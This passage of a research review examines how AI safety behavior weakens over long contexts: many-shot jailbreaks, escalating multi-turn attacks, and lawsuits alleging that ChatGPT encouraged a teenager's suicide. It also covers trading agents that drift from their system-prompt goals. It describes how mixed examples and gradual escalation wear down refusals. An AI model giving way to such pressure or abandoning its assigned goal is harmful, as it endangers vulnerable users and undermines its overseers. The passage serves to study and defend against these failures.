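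Two other results from Arora and colleagues limit that conclusion. Across seven models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, formulas with no basis in belief updating fitted the data about as well, so the good fit doesn't prove that models update beliefs. And in very small models they built for the purpose, enough further training did suppress learning from unwanted examples, though larger models needed more. Further training may therefore have failed in Llama because developers do so little of it compared with the original training, rather than because of a fixed limit.

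### Harmless and harmful examples teach different things

Most long conversations contain hundreds of helpful replies and no harmful ones. If those replies taught a model to comply with any request, every long chat would weaken its refusals. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by mixing examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests and examples of it helping with harmful ones. They asked four open-weight models 1,404 harmful questions, each with two different selections of examples.

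Replacing harmless examples with harmful ones clearly raised compliance in three of the four models, so the total number of compliant replies isn't all that matters. In the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compliance stayed low throughout, although the mix of examples had a small effect in longer contexts.

Dai and Patel next kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones. They summarized the results with the equation

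ln(odds of compliance) = β₀ + β₁ ln(*N*ₕ + 1) + β₂ ln(*N*ᵦ + 1)

where *N*ₕ is the number of harmful examples and *N*ᵦ the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means that harmless examples make the model less likely to answer the harmful question. The last column is calculated from β₂ and gives the change in the odds when 63 harmless examples join a context that had none.

| Model | β₂ | Change in odds |
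|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | −57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | −52% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, final version | −0.012 (not significant) | −5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +14% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, after supervised fine-tuning only | +0.092 | +47% |

In Gemma and Llama, placing examples of ordinary helpfulness before the harmful examples made refusals more likely. This order did not move the harmful examples further from the final question, so distance can't explain the result. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. That fits the belief account, in which these examples would be evidence for the default persona.

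The two OLMo rows show the effect of training, since the model's developers published versions from several stages. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples made the model more willing to answer harmful questions, as if it had learned to be agreeable in general. This effect disappeared after preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and it did not return after reinforcement learning. Harmful examples still raised compliance in the final version, so preference optimization did not stop the jailbreak. This evidence comes from one family of models because few developers publish their intermediate versions.

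The order of the examples mattered too. With equal numbers of both kinds, harmful examples had the largest effect when they came right before the final question. Putting them there instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. A formula that only counts examples can't produce this difference, so the belief account has to include at least some extra weight for recent evidence.

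Models can also copy one feature of the examples but not another. When every example began with "Answer:", Llama began 87 percent of its refusals that way. Gemma almost never copied an opening phrase when it refused, but often did when it complied. Gemma seems to stop following the examples altogether when it refuses.

### Warnings and filters

Other text in the context can counteract the examples. Anil and colleagues warned Claude 2.0, both before the conversation and after the final question, that the text might try to trick it. This reduced the success rate of attacks with 205 examples from 61 to 2 percent. Placing twenty examples of the assistant refusing harmful questions at the start instead reduced it only to 54 percent.

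If the model simply weighs one pattern against the other, 20 refusals should have little effect against 205 harmful answers. Two short warnings were far more effective, so an explicit instruction apparently has more influence than a few extra examples. The second warning's position at the very end may have helped, but the experiment did not test the two warnings separately.

This prompt-level fix worked in a very long context, but the study did not measure whether the warnings made Claude refuse harmless requests. The main text presents the 61 and 2 percent as results for questions about deception, while the appendix describes a sample from all the categories. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, places the technique among methods that classify and modify a prompt before it reaches the model. It adds that the company had put some defenses in place and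 was still studying their effect on usefulness.

Providers can also block such prompts altogether. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), prompts with 256 examples had no success against GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's filters rejected them. The filters protected the product, but because the model never answered the prompts, the result doesn't show whether the model itself would have resisted them.

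### Current models

Dai and Patel found that the original problem persists in some 2026 models. Gemma 4 31B was clearly susceptible, while GPT-OSS-20B resisted up to 128 examples. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B against this kind of context. If so, training can help more than it did in 2024. But resistance at 128 examples doesn't establish what would happen at 1,000, and public tests of that kind on the leading closed models are lacking.

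Much shorter histories still influence strong models when a request is borderline. Yang, Hong and colleagues (*Same Request, Different Boundary*, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 ambiguous questions about computer security. They inserted two invented replies before some of the questions, in which the assistant had either accepted or refused the same request. The models fully complied in 75.3 percent of cases with no history, 81.0 percent after acceptances and 57.8 percent after refusals.

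The refusals had the larger effect, partly because compliance was already high and had more room to fall than to rise. The effect also extended to unrelated requests. In a smaller test, compliance was 42 percent after refusals, 68 percent after acceptances of an unrelated request and 77 percent after acceptances of the same request. Clearly harmless questions were almost unaffected, with 397 of 400 answered in full even after refusals.

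### From invented examples to real conversations

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the history or had another model write it. Real conversations might produce the same effect if a model's own concessions act as examples for its next reply. Robinette and colleagues showed that edited replies act as examples for formatting rules, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models' past replies can carry errors and stylistic habits into later ones. Neither result is about safety, so direct evidence is still needed that a model's concessions weaken its safety behavior in this way.

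An invented history can contain 200 harmful answers, but in a real conversation a safety-trained model would refuse most of those questions, and its refusals would become examples too. With eight examples, Claude 2.0 still gave harmful replies in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. A real conversation would therefore have to begin with requests the model would grant and move gradually toward the forbidden request.

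Dana's questions about solvents and fumes follow this route. The pattern formed by the assistant's answers may determine whether they weaken its refusal to explain how to make a poisonous gas. Dai and Patel's results suggest that answers resembling ordinary safety advice would have little effect, or would even strengthen the refusal in some models. Answers that amount to partial instructions for the gas are closer to the harmful examples.

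Direct tests of small concessions give mixed results. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a study of 126,000 conversations by Meincke and colleagues, in which seven persuasion techniques raised average compliance with objectionable requests from 35 to 51 percent. The most effective technique was getting the model to commit to something smaller first. But Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect when an invented dialogue worked through a security task in steps, from an explanation to a limited demonstration. Full compliance with the next request fell from 74 to 57 percent, with decreases in six of the eight models and increases in two. Many of the new refusals referred to the earlier dialogue, so some models may treat a series of related requests as a warning sign.

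Jordan's own experiment left each model's real reply in the context. Nine models first received an extreme request designed to make them refuse, then a milder version that asked only for an unfavorable opinion about some type of institution. Compliance with the milder request fell from 25 to 2 percent in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 59 to 43 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it rose from 29 to 66 percent in Claude Opus 5 and also rose in three other Claude models. Simply copying the earlier refusal would not explain these increases. When the models answered one harmless factual question before the milder request, compliance fell in all nine, by 4 to 35 percentage points.

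These requests were mild, and the gains did not extend to refusals that Jordan took from public safety tests. Still, the results show that a model's reply can influence the next one not only through imitation. Opus 5 may have treated the milder request as a reasonable compromise, or it may have objected only to the extreme parts of the first request.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that models' replies kept getting less safe even as the messages of a persistent simulated user became less openly harmful. They suggest that earlier concessions may reinforce later ones. But the finding doesn't isolate the effect of those concessions, because the user's earlier harmful requests also stayed in the context, and a message that looks harmless can still pursue the same goal. To test that effect, researchers could take real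 conversations in which a model gave way, replace its concessions with refusals or neutral replies of the same length, leave the user's messages unchanged, and ask the final question again. If the model still gave way as often, its earlier concessions would not be the cause.

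## Does safety behavior weaken in long conversations?

Researchers can test whether refusals hold up when a model writes all its own replies by having a simulated user repeatedly press for the same forbidden thing and counting the safe replies at each turn.

### A user who doesn't give up

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models this way: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each conversation opened with a harmful request, either for medical advice that should come from a professional, such as how to dose a medication, or for information about building weapons. The researchers withheld the exact wording of both requests for safety reasons.

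A second copy of the same model played the user. Its task was to pursue the original request throughout the conversation, and it used no special jailbreak techniques, such as coded text. Llama Guard 4, a content classifier from Meta, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe.

Salmani and Lewis number the messages in a conversation by depth, starting at 0 with the opening request. The model's first reply is at depth 1, the user's next message is at depth 2, and so on. Replies therefore have odd depths, and a conversation that ends at depth 101 contains 51 replies.

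For short conversations, the researchers built a full tree. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two responses to each of those, and both sides continued this way. The number of messages doubled at each step, from 2 at depth 1 to 2,048 at depth 11. The researchers built ten trees for each model and request and scored every reply in them. Scoring every reply removes the risk of picking unusual branches, although two alternatives per step are still a small sample of what either side might have written.

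A full tree would have more than 10³⁰ branches at depth 101, too many to run, so the researchers tested long conversations by following single paths in which each side wrote one message per turn. They ran 2,500 such paths for each model and request. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 (6th reply) | Depth 101 (51st reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
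| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Most of the decline came early. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share fell from 96 percent at the first reply to 49 percent at the sixth, then to 31 percent over the next 45 replies. Salmani and Lewis put the start of the decline at depth 3 or 4, just after the user begins to push back. A six-round test of these models would have caught most of the problem, which a single-turn test would have missed almost entirely.

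The first-reply figures are based on the least data. Each tree has only two replies at depth 1, so ten trees have 20, and Gemma's 85 percent means 17 safe replies out of 20. The paper gives the same first-reply rates for the long conversations, which suggests that the researchers reused them. The rates later fall so far that the uncertainty in these first figures hardly matters.

### Persistence, luck and weaker refusals

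A persistent user would get further even with a model whose refusals never weakened. Suppose that every reply has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, regardless of what came before. The chance of at least one unsafe reply among *n* replies is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each reply had an independent 5 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be 26 percent over six replies and 93 percent over 51. But the share of unsafe replies at each point in the conversation would stay at 5 percent. Salmani and Lewis found that this share rose sharply as conversations went on, so the user's many attempts can't explain the result by themselves.

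A second possibility is that models rarely go back to refusing once they have given way. If a model had the same chance of giving way at every reply and never recovered, the safe share would fall steadily even though its refusals did not weaken. A fall from 96 to 49 percent over five replies implies a chance of about 12 percent per reply. At that rate, fewer than 1 percent of replies would still be safe at depth 101, but the actual average was 31 percent.

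The models must therefore have stayed safe much longer in some conversations than in others, or often returned to safe replies after an unsafe one. The averages are consistent with both explanations. To distinguish between them, Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests record when the first unsafe reply occurs and whether the model then returns to safe replies.

### How far the result reaches

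The study was meant to show that such a decline can happen, and two requests are too few to estimate how common it is. The medical request led to more unsafe replies than the weapons request in all three models. One reason may be that medical advice overlaps with ordinary help. Another may be the choice of judge, since Salmani and Lewis note that other judges could classify medical information and partial refusals differently. A judge that reads the whole conversation may also rate a late reply more harshly because the surrounding text has become more hostile.

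Using the same model for both roles kept the two sides equally capable, but each model then faced a different user, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The simulated user was also a safety-trained model, steered by a system prompt, and its messages became milder. After depths of 30 to 40, Llama Guard classified around half or more of them as safe. This could be instruction drift, if the simulated user stopped following its instruction to keep pushing. If so, a determined person might succeed more often at late depths than these figures indicate.

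Salmani and Lewis also say they did not set out to show that length alone causes the decline. As a conversation gets deeper, the user's demands and the model's replies accumulate along with the tokens. Skilled attackers don't need a long conversation. Salmani and Lewis cite Crescendo, a method from Russinovich and colleagues whose automated version succeeds on most tasks in fewer than five turns.

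### Three rounds of escalation

The steep fall in Liu, Li and colleagues' *JMedEthicBench* (2026) also happened over a very short span. The benchmark tests medical ethics in Japanese, using 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association on matters such as informed consent and end-of-life care. Five language models wrote 3,350 questions that would violate the guidelines. The researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused to answer.

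An automated search then found seven strategies for getting around refusals, some of which use history or creative writing as cover. Language models combined these strategies with the questions to produce more than 50,000 conversations. The final test set contains 2,345 of them, each three rounds long. Two models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the scores. One of the two models, DeepSeek-R1, had also helped write the questions and conversations.

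Across 22 models, the median score was about 9.5 in the first round, 6.5 in the second and 5.5 in the third. The requests changed from round to round, so the drop isn't clear evidence of rapid erosion. In the published example, the user starts with a harmless academic question, and the model's reply scores 10. The second message adds a creative framing, and the reply scores 6. The third message is openly harmful, and the model answers it and scores 1.

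The first reply scored so well because there was nothing to refuse. A model whose safety behavior stayed the same could still lose points as the requests got worse. Three rounds are also too few for a growing context to have much effect. The benchmark therefore measures how well models withstand gradual escalation. A measure of erosion would have to compare a model's reply to the final request with its reply to the same request sent as a first message.

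The filtering step offers only a rough comparison of that kind. It shows that models often refused to answer the original questions when asked directly, but it used a different set of models and detected refusals by searching for Japanese phrases such as "I am sorry".

Training made a large difference to how well models withstood the escalation. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 in all three rounds, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini stayed between 8 and 9. Several models with extra medical training fell below 4 by the third round. Two of these, from the II-Medical family, were built from general Qwen3 models and can be compared with them directly. The smaller Qwen3 model averaged 5.60 and its medical version 4.50, while the larger averaged 6.40 and its medical version 4.85. Specialized training can evidently weaken the effects of safety training, even when the specialty is medicine.

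The two judges' scores correlated only moderately on individual replies (0.64) but almost perfectly on the models' averages (0.98), so the ranking of models is more reliable than the score of any one reply. Liu and colleagues tested conversations of three rounds rather than five to seven, partly because 74 percent of the generated conversations had ended or reached their goal by the third round.

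### Why refusals rose in another experiment

These declines seem to conflict with the persona dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, in which models refused dangerous questions more often after 102 rounds than at the start. The difference lies in the content of the conversations. In the persona dialogues, a single dangerous question followed a long neutral conversation, with no earlier harmful requests or answers. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user pursued a harmful aim in every message.

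The models also started from different levels of safety. In the persona dialogues, they played characters that made them less careful, and they became safer as the characters faded. Salmani and Lewis's models started with their ordinary safety behavior, so they could mostly only become less safe.

Both results fit the many-shot experiments, where examples of harmful answers weakened refusals and examples of harmless help strengthened them in some models. A customer like Dana, who chats about furniture for a hundred messages and then asks how to make a poisonous gas, may be no more likely to get an answer than someone who opens with that question, but a customer who asks it in fifty different ways is more likely to get one.

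The decline that Salmani and Lewis found is harder to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that two invented refusals made models more cautious about the next request. Nearly all of Salmani and Lewis's conversations also began with a safe reply, yet by the sixth reply, half were unsafe. Yang and colleagues asked much stronger models ambiguous security questions, and their user did not argue with the refusals. Either difference could explain the opposite result.

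A direct test of conversation length would send a harmful request after fifty harmless rounds to a model without an assigned character, and compare the replies with those it gives when the same request is the first message. Neither experiment included that condition.

### Early warnings from products

Companies noticed problems in long chats before researchers had measured them. In February 2023, Microsoft capped conversations with its new Bing chatbot at five rounds per session after long chats had produced strange and hostile replies. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it relaxed the limit within days. A cap also stops harmless long conversations. Based on Salmani and Lewis's figures, it would be only a partial fix, because much of the decline happens within the first six replies.

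In its statement of August 26, 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that in longer ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

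Unlike a simulated attacker in an experiment, the user in this example isn't trying to wear the model down, though a person in distress may return to the same subject for weeks. Salmani and Lewis's results make OpenAI's account more plausible but don't test it. OpenAI's statement included no figures for the decline in long conversations, such as how often it occurred or after how many messages.

The statement also described a separate weakness in ChatGPT's classifiers, the programs that check its replies and block those that violate its safety training. They had let some harmful content through because they underestimated how serious it was. A harmful reply late in a chat can therefore reflect two failures, one in the model that wrote it and one in the classifier that should have blocked it.

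At the time, ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards in long conversations and looking for ways to make those safeguards work across conversations, so that a model could still respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

### The Raine lawsuit

On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their son Adam, who was 16 when he died in April 2025. They allege in their complaint that "ChatGPT pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organizations representing them, that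 it validated and encouraged his plans.

OpenAI's statement refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any, so it is not an admission about this one. The legal claims don't depend on whether safety training degrades. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists them as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. The last of these can make a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. One allegation in the complaint concerns a missing safeguard around the model rather than a weakening inside it. According to the complaint, OpenAI had technology that blocked users who sought copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

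Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs gave another explanation when they asked for their cases to proceed together. They blame ChatGPT's design, including a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, flattery and a tendency to prolong conversations. If they are right, ChatGPT's ordinary behavior may lead to harmful replies late in conversations with vulnerable users. OpenAI's explanation is that ChatGPT behaved correctly at first and that this behavior then weakened. A transcript could help distinguish the two explanations by showing whether ChatGPT responded well to a sign of danger and later responded badly to a similar one.

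In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raine case with 11 others, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. The order stayed all 12 cases until a judge was appointed to handle them together. By December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported on December 1 that the families were still fighting OpenAI in court.

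One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. If the courts disagree, a safeguard that works early in a conversation but fails later could count as a defect.

State governments have made similar complaints. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, following one by Florida in June. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. They also allege that some guardrails are easy to get around and that the company released models without enough safety testing.

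Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, and Google faced an earlier suit of this kind, from October 2024, over the death of a teenager who had reportedly become attached to a chatbot over several months. Salmani and Lewis cite that case and two others to argue that the harmful reply in such incidents is rarely the first one. They don't claim that the cases prove erosion, and one case can't be an example of it because the chatbot involved, Tessa, followed fixed rules and had no safety training that could erode. Tessa was meant for people with eating disorders, but it repeatedly recommended losing weight and restricting calories.

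### OpenAI's claim of 95 percent reliability

One of OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT after its August statement was to switch models during a conversation. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they apply safety guidelines more consistently. However, the new model still reads the earlier messages, so any influence they have can carry over.

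OpenAI then updated the default model on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported the first figure for long chats. The company estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of difficult long conversations, which were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. In a test with long conversations containing requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, the October model was safer than its predecessor, and its safety declined less as the conversations went on.

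This is good evidence of improvement, since the cases were deliberately hard. But the announcement doesn't define reliability, and its text doesn't give the number or length of the conversations. The figure also can't be compared directly with the same model's 91 percent score on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The two sets contain different cases, so a higher score on the long set doesn't mean the model was safer in long conversations than in short ones.

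OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use, so 95 percent reliability doesn't mean that 5 percent of real conversations go wrong. The number of people affected could still be large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. According to the plaintiffs' petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, OpenAI counted more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so that share would be about a million people a week.

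Part of the uncertainty comes from the grading standard. Clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable for OpenAI agreed with each other in 71 to 77 percent of cases. A score above 90 percent therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's written guidelines, which experts might apply differently in hard cases.

A lawsuit from October 2026 concerns events after this update. According to Focal News and KQED, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT's conversations with him changed after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. The family says the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor. When he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March, it allegedly continued the conversation and romanticized death.

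If the account is accurate, it resembles the persona drift that Lu and colleagues found in conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI. But it is one side's description of one case, and it can't show that the October figure was wrong, because a model can be reliable in 95 percent of hard conversations and still fail badly in others.

### Warning signs spread over many messages

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, described a related problem in which a message seems harmless alone but the pattern across a long conversation is worrying. The company said it had improved how ChatGPT recognizes such patterns, and it gave details on May 14 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

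The newer cases show a different failure from the August 2025 example, in which the danger was explicit and the model's response to it got worse. In the newer cases, the final request looks ordinary, and only the earlier messages show that the model should be careful. So although a long history can weaken safety behavior, a safe reply may also depend on that history. Suppose Dana writes at midnight that she can't go on, then talks about her wardrobe for an hour and asks which solvents are dangerous in a closed room. If the model answered that question as it would for anyone else, it would fail her even though it had kept its usual standards.

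OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier context when it judges a later request, which changes the model's weights. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that another model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They give the model information about earlier conversations that it would otherwise lack. Because a safety summary is text that the model reads, it helps only if the model takes it sufficiently into account.

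In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a summary that misstates what someone said could make the model too cautious or not cautious enough. OpenAI also found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

The main results are percentage improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe reply in internal tests that imitate high-risk situations. The announcement gives no absolute rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

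The numbers do put an upper limit on the earlier performance. The share of safe replies can't exceed 100 percent, so if it grew by a factor of 1.5, it started at 67 percent or below. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to all four results.

| Test | Type of risk | Improvement | Highest possible earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
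| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

The calculation assumes OpenAI means relative growth in the share of safe replies. If it means percentage points, the limits are lower, at 50 percent for the first row. The results for several conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

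A model that was already above 95 percent in October 2025 could not have improved by 50 percent on the same test. The two announcements must therefore report different measurements, probably because they used different cases. A request for self-harm instructions is easy to recognize even late in a conversation, but it is much harder to recognize that an ordinary question has become dangerous because of something the user wrote an hour earlier. In cases of this harder kind where the risk was suicide or self-harm, the model before the update gave the intended reply at most about two-thirds of the time.

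## Do agents keep their goals and rules over long tasks?

In the conversations described so far, someone responds to each of the model's replies. An agent may work through dozens of steps alone, and most of its context comes from tools, documents and its own earlier actions. Throughout, it has to keep to its goal and follow the rules about how to pursue it. The goal is usually in the system prompt, which stays in the context to the end. Rules often arrive later, in a user's message or a file, and compaction can delete them.

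### A trading agent under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic measurement of goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. The agent in the study manages a stock portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt gives it one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter, which counts as one step, the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, looks up the companies' emissions, and trades stocks. The fast-growing stocks all have high emissions, so the agent can't serve both goals.

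The pressure to drift comes from text in the simulated environment, none of which instructs the agent to adopt a different goal. News articles describe competitors who do better with the opposite strategy, clients and employees send emails complaining about the fund's direction, and coworkers ask distracting technical questions. Once the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, other articles praise the change. Emails were most effective when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by describing a pension fund that needed higher returns, so training a model to be helpful may make it less likely to follow its system prompt here.

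For each run, Arike and colleagues calculated φ, the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks matching its goal. They compared this with a baseline run without pressure:

goal drift = φ(baseline) − φ(pressure)

If an agent invests 80 percent of its money in matching stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero, and the maximum score is 1.

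The study tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs of 30 quarters per condition. When the system prompt only stated the goal of maximizing profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was to minimize emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The researchers then added two sentences telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other. This nearly eliminated the drift over all 30 quarters.

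The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because all the baseline runs used the stricter prompt. The high scores for the plain prompt therefore combine the effects of the pressure and the weaker wording. Even if nobody had complained, an agent told only to maximize profits might have given some weight to emissions, starting in the first quarter.

### Returning to a goal after a detour

In a harder version, the agent had to maximize profits until the fund held $5 billion, then switch to minimizing emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers set the fund to reach that amount after 2 to 64 quarters, but the agent had to check the figure itself. They scored the ten quarters after that point, with and without pressure, and used the strict wording throughout.

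Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly, even with more than 100,000 tokens in its context. Its drift score for new investments was zero in all 240 runs, and it held on to slightly too many old stocks only under the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters, or about 15,000 tokens, without any pressure. Every model in the study drifted under some conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score was above 0.9 with the plain prompt and a profit goal, so its near-perfect result depended on a carefully worded prompt.

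Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks when there was no pressure, but kept more of the wrong ones as the first phase grew longer. Checking only new purchases would have missed this.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues changed the history in several ways. When they replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. Clearing the context but leaving the agent with the same portfolio also removed most of the drift. When they kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the agents were imitating their history.

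The nonsense test is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools, and this counts as maximum drift, so the test shows that agents imitate but doesn't show that agents adopt a rival goal. Most correlations between this test and the original drift were also not statistically significant. The conclusion is more convincing alongside Robinette and colleagues' experiments, in which editing a model's earlier replies changed whether it followed a rule.

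At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. Agents that had drifted more were more likely to name the wrong goal or mix it with the right one. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases correctly, then wrote that it was now selecting investments purely for their returns. In another, stating the goal led GPT-4o to identify the high-emission stocks it still held and plan to sell them. Asking an agent for its goal may therefore be more informative than asking a chatbot to recite a formatting rule, which the models in Zhu and Yuan's study could usually do even after breaking the rule.

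### Taking over from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift*, from March 2026, repeated the trading simulation with newer models and the goal of maximizing profits. Under direct pressure, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or near zero drift for 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did much worse when they had to continue a task that GPT-4o mini had started. Each model managed the portfolio for ten quarters, picking up from the same 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had given in to the pressure. The system prompt with the original goal was still in context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude, which reason before they act, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.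 Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

The researchers ran two further tests to examine why. In the goal reversal test, a model pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions. In the instruction conflict test, they put a request for profits in the system prompt and a request for low emissions in a user message right after it. The table compares the results from ten runs per model in each test.

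| Model | After GPT-4o mini's history | After its own goal changed | System prompt against user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Switched | Followed system prompt in 100% of runs |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Switched | Followed system prompt in 100% of runs |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal | Third-best result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
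| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Inconsistent | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Inconsistent | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Inconsistent | Switched | Better than without thinking |

*Inherited Goal Drift* concludes that how reliably a model puts system instructions above a user's is a poor predictor of how well it resists drift. The two GPT models were the best at both, but the other models didn't follow this pattern. Qwen3-235B came third in the conflict test, yet it was among the models most likely to drift when given a history that already contained drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user in the conflict test but switched goals without difficulty when their system prompt changed. The study covered seven model versions from four companies, which is enough to show that a model can have one ability without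 the other, but not to estimate how closely the two are related in general.

The difference makes sense because a user's message to minimize emissions is an instruction, while GPT-4o mini's past trades are not. A rule about whose instructions take priority can help a model decide whether to follow the message, but it doesn't cover the trades.

Some of the measured drift consists of old mistakes that the new model failed to undo. The study scores the whole portfolio at each step:

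drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *B*) / *T*

*A* is the money in stocks that match the goal, *B* is the money in stocks that don't, and *T* is the total. Suppose a model inherits $90 million in stocks that don't match the goal and invests $10 million of new money in stocks that do. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (10 − 90) / 100 = 0.9, close to the maximum, even though its only purchase matched the goal.

This pattern was common in a longer test, where GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and ten more failing to switch back. Most of the newer models recognized the correct goal and invested each new budget to meet it, but they didn't sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero within ten quarters. The researchers count keeping the old stocks as drift because the system prompt explicitly told the agent to move existing investments too, and the same models had done so in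 other settings.

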